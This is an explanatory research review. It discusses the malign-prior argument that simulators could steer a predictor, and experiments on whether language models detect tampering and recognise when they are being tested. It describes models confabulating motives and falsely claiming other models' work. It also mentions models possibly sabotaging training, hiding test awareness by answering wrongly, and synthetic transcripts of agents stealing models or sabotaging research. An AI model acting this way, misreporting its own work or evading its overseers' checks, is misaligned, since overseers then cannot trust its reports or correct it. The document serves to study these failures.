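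*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) explains why this ideal might be dangerous. Suppose the data are what a person types. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our whole universe and picks out the keystrokes. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write the keystrokes in a place the program reads. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so if the other universe has simpler laws, the third program might be the shortest.

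Xu guesses that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a method for reading certain cells might take about 16 bytes in total. Allowing for error, he puts the range at 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so describing the extra universe would add little to the total.

The inhabitants could work out which parts of their universe a short program is likely to read. They could write accurate predictions of our data there until an important decision, then write whatever served their aims. The prior is *malign* if beings like these control a substantial share of its predictions.

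Matolcsi thinks the argument does not need the universal prior. In his version, the simulators gain weight by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's a single simulation may be enough if it has a short description.

### Two hypotheses that agree until the decision

Suppose a predictor considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, a physical camera records a real world. Under the second, simulators supply exactly the same footage until an important decision, and then show whatever suits them. The owner asks how likely the later footage is to look good under plan A and under plan B. The numbers in this table are invented. The first and last rows show what each hypothesis predicts alone, and the other rows are weighted averages of the two predictions.

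| Weight on the simulation | Plan A looks good | Plan B looks good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 30% |
| 1% | 89% | 31% |
| 20% | 73% | 43% |
| 50% | 48% | 63% |
| 90% | 14% | 89% |
| 100% | 5% | 95% |

The recommendation switches from A to B when the weight on the simulation passes 40%. A million accurate predictions before the decision would not change that weight, because both hypotheses give the footage the same probability. The recommendation therefore depends on the starting weights. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, the simulation would have a weight of about 0.1% if its description were 10 bits longer than the physical camera's, and about 99.9% if it were 10 bits shorter.

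Ordinary tampering can have the same structure. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) compares a theory of the world with a theory of the process that records it. The data do not start to favour the second theory until the recording first fails, and by then it may be too late for the owner.

The problem arises partly because the predictor combines its hypotheses into one number. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an AI that imitates a human, keeps all the leading models of that human, and asks for help when it is uncertain. A similar predictor could warn the owner that its leading hypotheses disagree about the two plans, although nobody could yet tell it which hypothesis was right.

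Matolcsi would instead change the question so that each hypothesis is weighted by how much the decision matters under it, because far more depends on the decision if the world is real. If the decision mattered 1,000 times more in a real world, the simulation hypothesis would have less than 1% of the combined weight even at 90% probability, and plan A would win.

### Predictors with fixed, physical cameras

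Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, would prefer a predictor that gives no weight to the possibility that its world is a simulation. They call any process that turns the world into a predictor's data a "camera". A language model's camera includes everything from people posting text on the internet to developers collecting and filtering it.

A *general inductor* assumes nothing about its camera and considers every process that could have produced its data, including simulated ones. Hubinger and colleagues want a predictor with a fixed, physical idea of its camera, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. This predictor may be unsure about some details, but it considers only physical processes that exist in the world today. A simulated camera would be a different camera, so what it would show is irrelevant to the predictions.

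Careful prompting can't achieve the same thing, since simulators could supply anything a prompt contains, and prompts that describe unlikely events raise the probability the predictor assigns to being in a simulation. Suppose a predictor initially puts that probability at one in a million, and a prompt describes an event that has a one-in-a-million chance in the real world but that simulators would certainly arrange. After reading the prompt, the predictor should consider it about equally likely that the event is real and that it is simulated.

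Hubinger and colleagues are quite unsure which kind of predictor training would produce. A model doesn't need to keep track of possible simulations to get a good training score, so it might not use any capacity on them. But if it learned a very general method of searching for explanations, making it a general inductor, the search would include simulations. Hubinger and colleagues think the general inductor is probably the simpler design, since a predictor with a fixed camera also has to store a rule about which sources of data count.

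Developers could shorten that rule by collecting the data as simply as possible. The paper suggests this mainly to make honest predictors more competitive with deceptive ones, but it should also narrow the gap with general inductors. Alternatively, a predictor could consider the simulation but refuse to be influenced by it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think this would require something more like an agent, which they are trying to avoid.

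Developers will probably need to look inside a predictor to find out whether it compares possible sources of its data or assumes one particular source. Both kinds can make the same predictions on all ordinary data.

In a related test, the researchers showed text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. However, it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York dated July. The researchers weakly believe that the model took text about the future to be fiction. These answers are too erratic to be good evidence of what the model takes its camera to be.

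### What a direct question would add

In the table row that gives the simulation 90% weight, the predictor seems to favour plan B strongly. If the owner asked how likely the data was to have come from a simulation, an honest answer would reveal the reason, and the owner could disregard the recommendation.

Christiano has made a general case for expecting such questions to work. Suppose developers had an overseer that could answer questions using all of a model's knowledge. The model might try to sabotage its training by behaving badly whenever training moves towards settings it is trying to avoid. To do this, it must know how its behaviour affects its training. The overseer would have the same knowledge, so developers could block the sabotage by asking the overseer what score the model should receive. Similarly, if a model could work out what simulators want and adjust its predictions, the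 overseer could report this.

This argument assumes that developers have already solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and that the solution covers what a model knows about itself. Christiano thinks it probably would, because a model acquires self-knowledge the same way it acquires other knowledge, by learning to score well in training. But he accepts that knowledge gained by introspection may be different and need a special solution.

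If a model is asked whether it is in a simulation and answers by predicting what text will come next, its answer is one more observation. Under the simulation hypothesis, the simulators choose that observation, and they would have good reason to choose "no". Hubinger and colleagues see a similar difficulty with asking a predictor how to use it safely, because people would still need some reason to think the answer predicted what a human would say rather than what a dangerous AI would say.

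The objection does not apply in the same way to a direct translator, which would read from the predictor's internal state how much weight it puts on being in a simulation, without forecasting any further observation. The simulators could affect that weight only through what the predictor believed about them. But a direct translator would be hard to train for this question, because nobody knows the correct answers, and a human simulator would give the answer people expect.

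The wording of the question would matter too. If the owner asked whether the diamond was safe, a predictor that believed in the simulators might honestly answer that there was no diamond. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer complains to the oracle that helped give away his planet, and it replies that he doesn't exist. A more useful question would be whether the diamond is safe *if the cameras are physical*. A direct translator could answer this from the predictor's first hypothesis, whereas a model that only predicts text would treat the condition as more text that simulators could have written.

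### Doubts about the argument

Some critics think hypotheses with hostile simulators would have very little weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a hidden agenda tends to make a hypothesis less accurate and also makes it longer, so that even 10 extra bits would cut its weight 1,024-fold. Xu answers this sort of objection by arguing that the program does not need to contain the agenda, because the agenda belongs to beings that evolve inside the simulated universe and predict accurately in order to gain influence. His reply depends on very short programs being able to produce such beings, for which he has only rough estimates.

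Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor that distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that users can ask what is true and not just what a person would say. Training would push its answers towards the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and prior. They argue that dangerous predictors would be rare, because serious harm requires many coordinated departures from those probabilities or very large ones, and training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. But if those probabilities gave a large weight to the hypothesis that simulators run its world, a perfectly trained predictor would do the same. They leave open whether such a predictor would recognise the relevant dangers, and acknowledge that a model could have beliefs it cannot put into words.

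Michael Cohen doubts that the simulated beings could carry out their plan. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, he argues that they cannot learn from observation which features of their universe the program will output, so they can only guess. Christiano replies that they could try many places at once, and that a program is more likely to read a signal built to attract attention than the pixels of some camera on Earth.

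In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that no program can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone using an approximation, but practical approximations favour fast programs, and a universe full of nested simulations would be extremely slow. One commenter answered that rough reasoning might be enough, just as an expert who advises a government can guess which advisers it will trust without building a copy of the government.

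Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument but now finds it more plausible, as *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains. Solomonoff's ideal predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer, so its own situation would be surprising, and simulators who target decision-makers would help explain it. But the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and contain a lot of computing power. The simulators would also have to care strongly about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and Matolcsi also thinks the argument probably won't matter in the real world, at least for some time. Even if a language model's predictions resemble those of Solomonoff's predictor, this does not show that the model compares whole universes to make them.

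In *We can imagine two regimes*, part of an exchange on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, Christiano (2015) discussed how confident an AI might become that it was in a simulation. He wrote that people could cope if this belief caused only a few errors, provided they corrected them and a few errors could not do serious damage. An AI that was 99.999% sure could make tens of thousands of errors, which would be dire. But he called this a failure of learning, because after about a hundred wrong predictions the AI should have learned that it was not in a simulation.

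This works if the suspected simulators intervene often. If the AI expects simulators to intervene visibly at half of all decisions, each decision without an intervention halves the odds that it is in a simulation, and 17 such decisions lower the probability from 99.999% to below 50%. But the simulators in the table do nothing unusual before the one decision that matters, so the AI would have no errors to learn from.

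Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, questioned whether the belief would be an error, because a distant superintelligence could run millions of copies of the AI, so that most of them were in simulations. A method that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false assumed too much philosophy. If Yudkowsky is right, the real AI and its simulated copies would all honestly answer that they are probably in a simulation. The AI's overseers could not calculate a false-alarm rate for that answer, because they have no set of worlds they know to be real or simulated.

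## Experiments that tamper with sensors, text and internal states

Researchers can check a model's answer about a change they made themselves, but nobody can check its answer about whether its whole world is a simulation. They have given models false measurements, inserted text into their earlier replies, edited their reasoning and altered their internal activations. Models can report some of these changes when asked, but they rarely mention them otherwise. They seem to detect changes to text mostly because the text looks odd, which another reader could also notice. The best evidence that a model can draw on its own internal states comes from experiments that leave the text unchanged.

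### Sensors

In 2023, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* turned the SmartVault problem into a task that researchers could score. It introduced four text datasets, where each case has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and used language models that could predict those measurements. A detector has to distinguish real successes from successes faked by tampering. The paper's detectors beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left a lot of room for improvement.

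This kind of detector gives each case a score, so it doesn't test whether the model would report the tampering if asked. The cases are also prepared in advance, whereas in the SmartVault the tampering results from the AI's search for good footage. For future work, the paper recommends training a policy (a model that chooses actions) and measuring success more directly. It also suggests that researchers developing general methods for reading a model's internals test them on cases of tampering.

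The experiments below put the question to the model itself, and they change something closer to it than a sensor.

### Words the model did not write

If someone inserts a confession to fraud into a model's earlier reply, the model may reject it because it objects to fraud, without recognising that anyone inserted it. Wang and colleagues, whose study of prefills came up earlier, therefore built their main test from 1,527 harmless choices, such as between a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions for which it always chose the same option. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option, let the model continue, and asked whether any of its earlier content came from someone else.

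Detection rates varied widely among the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected many more insertions than Claude Opus 4.5, catching 89% of planted reasoning and 66% of planted answer openings. Its false-alarm rate for openings was 2.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 25. Four other models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost no insertions.

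A model can also drop a planted opinion without saying that anyone planted it. One inserted reply praised manicured lawns. When the user asked for a final answer, Claude Opus 4.5 switched to a wildflower garden. It said its first answer had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued", making up a motive for a choice it hadn't made.

Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the planted reasoning more often on questions about ethics and about AI systems seeking power, in 87% of cases compared with 49% for the harmless choices. Yet its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. It typically attributed the planted reasoning to a leading question or its own overthinking. So an overseer can't conclude that a model knows about the tampering just because it returns to its usual view.

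The results depend heavily on how researchers ask. Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy at detecting planted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when it could think before answering. It did worse in every comparison when asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of inserted text. A warning at the start of the conversation also raised detection, but it made Claude abandon its own answer more often when its earlier replies were genuine (12% of the time instead of 1%).

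Wang and colleagues sorted the reasons Claude Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 cases where it correctly detected inserted text. For planted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible tag opening a block of reasoning, which Claude rarely writes in reply to casual questions. For planted openings, 77% cited a style unlike its own. For complete earlier replies that were planted, 69% cited style and 50% cited a contradiction between the reply and what Claude said next.

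These explanations are also self-reports and could be wrong, but other experiments also suggest that style matters. When a different model rephrased the insertions while keeping their arguments, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would detect them rose almost fivefold. When the writer of the insertions had five samples of Claude's normal replies to imitate, the detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning and from 35% to zero for planted openings. Even some weak detectors respond when the difference in style is large enough. Gemma 3 27B, for example, flagged 96% of insertions written in a babyish internet dialect full of "uwu" and stuttered words.

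Longer transcripts contain more clues, some of them misleading. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as stealing a copy of a model or sabotaging research. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. But the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Claude behaving this way, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate.

They could do so for ordinary programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made, and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Some models were generally more likely to claim work that had succeeded.

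In another case, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 found the tags and cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags shifted its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on one set of chats. Claude could therefore answer correctly by relying on tags that would not exist outside this test.

### Noticing without a question

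Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, both with a particular reply intact and with that reply replaced by one from another source. The original replies came from existing collections, not from the tested model, so the task was to spot a change of author within a conversation. When the models were asked how likely it was that someone had inserted a particular reply, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o and two smaller GPT models scored below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate the original replies as more likely to have been inserted than the replacements.

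The researchers then asked each model just to continue the conversation. For every model, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced a reply with a passage about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when it was only asked to continue, it ignored the passage and carried on with the conversation.

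A model may detect tampering without mentioning it, because a user who asks for help doesn't usually want a comment on the transcript. So an overseer can't treat the lack of a report as evidence that the inputs are unaltered.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tried cruder tampering that is harder to ignore. Whenever a model wrote the word "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before the model continued. Each of 19 open-weight models answered 100 factual questions with each of 101 substitutions, for a total of 10,100 trials per model. Three other language models then judged the replies by majority vote.

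Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies said that a word was out of place, 62% to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word, and 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer. These categories overlap. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that one word had replaced another, and no model's rate exceeded 1.3%.

Models that remarked on the word usually explained it away. Gemma 3 27B said it had written "scarf" to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B took "doormat" for a typo in the user's question. One of the 101 substitutions, the phrase "Mandela effect", offers a hint because it refers to false memories that many people share. It raised the share of replies that flagged the oddity from 16% to 22%, but also raised the share that became incoherent from 78% to 89%.

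Cetoli also measured *surprisal*, which is −ln *p* for a word the model gave probability *p*. Less expected words have higher surprisal. After a swap, the average surprisal of the next few words rose in every model, by 0.06 to 0.54, so the models gave the words they went on to write roughly 6% to 42% less probability than in an untouched answer.

Cetoli reads this as a gap between what a model registers internally and what it reports. The gap is real, but the rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models represent the tampering, because a nonsensical word makes any text harder to continue, whoever put it there. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, flagged only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B flagged 46% with a rise of 0.18. The benchmark doesn't include a question about what happened, so some models might have identified the swap if asked. It also leaves out the largest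 models.

### Edits to the chain of thought

Editing a model's reasoning could matter more than editing its answers, because the reasoning shapes what the model does next. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They changed half of the chains of thought, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The changes ranged from adding an irrelevant step to deleting the second half of the chain.

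Without a warning that someone might have modified their reasoning, the models performed at chance. Even with the warning, they generally did only modestly better, and often not significantly better. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than chance when the second half of the reasoning was missing. The models did no better when they had to mention a change while still reasoning than when they judged the finished reasoning afterwards.

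To see whether the models had any special insight into their own reasoning, Napa and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning from other models. Any such insight would have to come from a model's weights and the text so far, because these determine its activations. The activations are the same, apart from rounding, whether the model just wrote the text or someone pasted it in, so the model has no separate record of having written it.

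A model can compare each word of a piece of reasoning with what it would have predicted at that point. Its own reasoning should match these predictions better than another model's does, so edits to it should stand out more. A model that used this comparison would therefore detect edits to its own reasoning better than edits to another model's, while one that only looked for things that don't make sense would detect both about equally well.

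Napa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models. Two of them, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning than on their own.

The kinds of edit that the models could find support the same conclusion. In a further test, the researchers told the models that someone had changed one step and asked which one. On the general knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant extra step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a missing or paraphrased step in less than 10%. Any attentive reader can spot an irrelevant step, whereas a paraphrase would stand out mainly to a model that compared the wording with its own. When the extra step was on topic but didn't follow from the others, the models' accuracy at detecting a change fell well below 50%.

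These results do not rule out special insight in other models. Scores this close to chance make any advantage hard to detect, and Napa and colleagues could not test the leading proprietary models because their interfaces don't allow edits to the reasoning. Claude's sensitivity to style in the prefill experiments suggests that some models compare text with how they would have written it. But another model could learn Claude's style from examples, so this sensitivity is not yet evidence of private access.

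The three text studies show a similar difference between what models report when asked and what they report unprompted, although they measured it differently.

| Experiment | After a question or warning | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, replaced replies | AUROC of up to 0.80 | Under 1% of continuations mention tampering |
| Napa and colleagues, edited reasoning | Usually modestly above 50% accuracy | About 50% accuracy |
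| Cetoli, swapped words | Not tested | 1–46% of replies flag the odd word, and under 0.1% report a swap |

### Models that predict themselves

An older experiment found that models know themselves clearly better than they know other models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". If it is asked what the second letter of its response would be, it should answer "o" without first writing the word.

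Models were poor at predicting their own answers until Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own answers and GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same number of examples for each. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

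The researchers then changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no further practice at predicting itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

The ability was narrow, however. The models failed to beat a simple baseline when predicting features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-knowledge also gave no advantage in predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

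Researchers also dispute what the advantage means. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues later found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, and they found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. If they are right, a model may predict itself well by answering the embedded question much as it normally would, without examining its internal states. Either way, these experiments test whether a model can predict what it would do, which it could do well without knowing anything about what someone has just done to it.

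### Concepts injected into activations

Researchers can avoid giving clues in the text by changing a model's activations instead of its text. Nobody could then find the change by reading the transcript, so a correct report has to depend on something inside the model. Jack Lindsey used this approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, including in the "all caps" injection described earlier.

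For the systematic version, Lindsey prepared similar injections for 50 random words and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. This last requirement excludes cases in which the model writes about amphitheatres, for example, and then infers the injection from its own text.

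Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 clean trials. The actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, so on these data alone the likelihood ratio could be as low as about 7.

The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones could dominate its output. After a strong injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust. At intermediate strengths, it sometimes denied that anything had happened even though the concept appeared in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

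A model that correctly reports an injection may still describe it wrongly. Lindsey also injected random directions, which correspond to no known concept. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, though this took a much larger injection. The concepts it named followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. The model also described how some injections felt, but the experiment could not check those descriptions.

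The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Claude said yes in 20% of clean trials and 42% of trials with an injection, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Only 2 of the 50 responses to an injection suggested real awareness of it. An overseer who didn't already suspect this kind of tampering would probably ask a similarly vague question.

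In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic result with a range of prompts and again found moderate hit rates and no false alarms. In their main prompt, they told the model that half of the trials would contain an injection. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as the assistant character that developers create in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This fits Lindsey's finding that models without post-training had no more hits than false alarms. The replication is not fully independent, because Lindsey co-wrote the paper.

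**Intended and planted words.** Lindsey used injections to investigate how a model recognises a prefill. He asked Claude to read a sentence and reply with a word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the concept "bread" into Claude's activations while it was reading the sentence. Claude was more likely to accept the planted word as its own, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the planted word had appeared. The model therefore seems to check the word against what it had been preparing to say. The models in the reasoning experiments showed no sign of making this kind of comparison with their own predictions.

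The result is evidence that Claude has some private access to its internal states, but it also shows that someone who could plant both a word and the matching internal state could make Claude claim a word it never chose. Lindsey's comparison used only planted words, so it doesn't measure how often Claude wrongly disowns words it did choose.

Detecting injected thoughts and answering questions about planted words may also rely on different parts of the network. Lindsey's injections changed the answers about planted words most when made just over halfway through the network. Injections at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had little effect on those answers. A model that is good at one kind of report may therefore be poor at the other.

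### The bias towards "yes"

An injection could also produce correct reports without any self-knowledge, by making a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection would not reveal this bias, because the injection causes it. The model would answer "no" in those trials and "yes" in the others, as if it had detected the injection.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this bias in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They injected concepts and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the probability of "yes" was about 2%, considering only "yes" and "no" as answers. The strongest injection into the first layer raised this to about 32%. When the researchers counted any rise above the usual level as a detection, accuracy was 97.3%.

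They then made the same injections and asked control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The preference for "yes" rose by 3.22 in log-odds on these questions, compared with 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. A general shift toward "yes" therefore explains the result without any self-knowledge.

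Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers at the strength used in the main experiment. He also tried a version in which Claude could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without saying "yes". It still succeeded in 18% of trials.

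The bias therefore explains the result in the small model but probably not the one in Claude. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the ability may appear only in larger models, or that tests need stricter controls. The post *Introspection or confusion?* also attributes the effect in small models to noise. It argues that Lindsey did not convincingly separate introspection from the confusion that an injection causes.

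Asking the model to name the concept only partly solves the problem. An injection of "dust" makes the word "dust" more likely in anything the model writes, so a general push towards "yes" and a push towards "dust" could together produce a correct report. Requiring the model to report the injection before it mentions the word doesn't fully fix this, because both pushes are present from the start. The control with unrelated questions is therefore very important for the results with Claude.

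Some experiments rule out a bias towards answering "yes" by not asking a yes-or-no question. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injection. They then swapped the strengths, so that a habit of choosing the first sentence would cancel out. Llama was right up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In another test, the model had to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection, and its accuracy reached 88%, against 10% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the concept in later layers.

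So the same small model that showed no self-knowledge in the yes-or-no test could still use information about its altered activations. How strongly this supports introspection depends on how hard that information is to find, which Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured directly in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model with released versions from throughout its training. They then asked the model which sentence had changed and compared its answer with that of a probe that read its activations.

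| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% | 11.1% |

Early in training, a simple probe could read the information, but the model could not use it to answer. The model learned to do so later, without post-training. The base models in Lindsey's experiments could not reliably detect injected concepts, so locating a disturbance and reporting an unexpected thought seem to depend on training in different ways.

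The model's success also depended on where the researchers made the change. When they injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. They had chosen the more favourable setting after comparing several, so 89.6% is closer to the model's best performance than to its typical one. A model's failure to detect changes at one layer is not good evidence that it can't detect them at another.

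Rubin and colleagues found that a probe could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. Scrambling the labels reduced this to about chance. In further tests with random networks, some of the signal remained after 256 more tokens of text, although the prompt contained no question about altered sentences. A random network hasn't learned anything about tampering, so the signal is a trace of the disturbance that the network's structure carries forward to later words.

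This makes success at locating an injection weaker evidence of a broad ability to introspect. Training may have taught the model to detect one conspicuous trace, and those left by a faked camera feed or a hidden motive may be much less accessible. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) go further and argue that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection, because a model may be matching surface patterns. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison doesn't establish the mechanism either. A probe and a model can both give the right answer while relying on different features of the activations.

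## Experiments that ask models whether they are being tested

Researchers can also check a model's self-reports without tampering with anything. They ask the model whether it is being tested, both in tests and in real use, and compare its answers. The strongest models distinguish the two fairly well when asked, but they often don't bring up testing unprompted. Most of the clues they use seem to be in the text, where another reader could find them too.

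Researchers ask the question in two main ways. In the first, they show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. The model acts as an outside judge, even if the transcript is one of its own. In the second, they load the transcript into the model's context, as though the model had just taken part in it, and add a *follow-up question* as the user's next message. This question asks the model about its own situation and can come in the middle of a task.

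Both methods measure a model's ability to recognise a test when asked. To measure its tendency to mention tests unasked, researchers search its reasoning and replies for remarks about them. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or it may not consider that it is being tested until a question raises the idea. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that a question like "Does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of a test. A correct answer therefore shows what a model can work out once someone asks, which may differ from what it believed during the task.

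### Recognising tests when asked

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) first systematically measured whether models can recognize tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to classify each as a test or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

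*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method for newer models. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from tests, such as exam questions, hacking challenges and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and 333 come from real use, such as coding sessions that users donated. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, each with two possible answers. The model's score for the transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test.

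Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than that developer's older ones. For example, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4.

Li and colleagues also found that no single set of questions works well for every model. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for all the models. Li and colleagues instead wrote or adapted 20 questions, tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts, and kept the best combination for each model. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over the older set, but AUROC did not improve for three of the six models compared. One question, about who benefits from the interaction, was useful for five of these models but no better than guessing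 for GPT-5.4.

The effect of wording can be much larger on particular tests. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, one on software repair and one on professional tasks. When they asked whether the motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. When they asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can consist of practical tasks. But an overseer who asked only the first question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise these tests.

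Fitting the questions to a model requires transcripts whose origin is known, and nobody has these for tampering that people can't recognise.

A benchmark that takes its real conversations mainly from one developer's models can also make a judge look better or worse than it is. Li and colleagues took real coding sessions with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and had each model judge how realistic every session was. All six rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The model that wrote a session accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, although all the sessions were real. When the researchers kept only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply, the tasks from the Claude sessions looked the most test-like. The judges had apparently been responding to Claude's writing style.

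If a question about tests makes a model more suspicious of everything, its scores rise for real and test transcripts alike, and their order stays the same. This does not affect AUROC, which depends only on that order. A general bias towards "yes" is harmless for the same reason. AUROC would still be misleading if the question raised suspicion mainly about ambiguous real conversations. Li and colleagues also assume that models answer honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A model could hide its awareness of tests by giving wrong answers.

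### Raising the matter unasked

Li and colleagues trace the first reports of evaluation awareness to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. During a search task, its output included an unprompted remark that an out-of-place sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how often models mention that they might be in a test when they are given chances to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It told the models that they were research assistants inside an AI company, and a second AI played the users and supplied the tool results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%.

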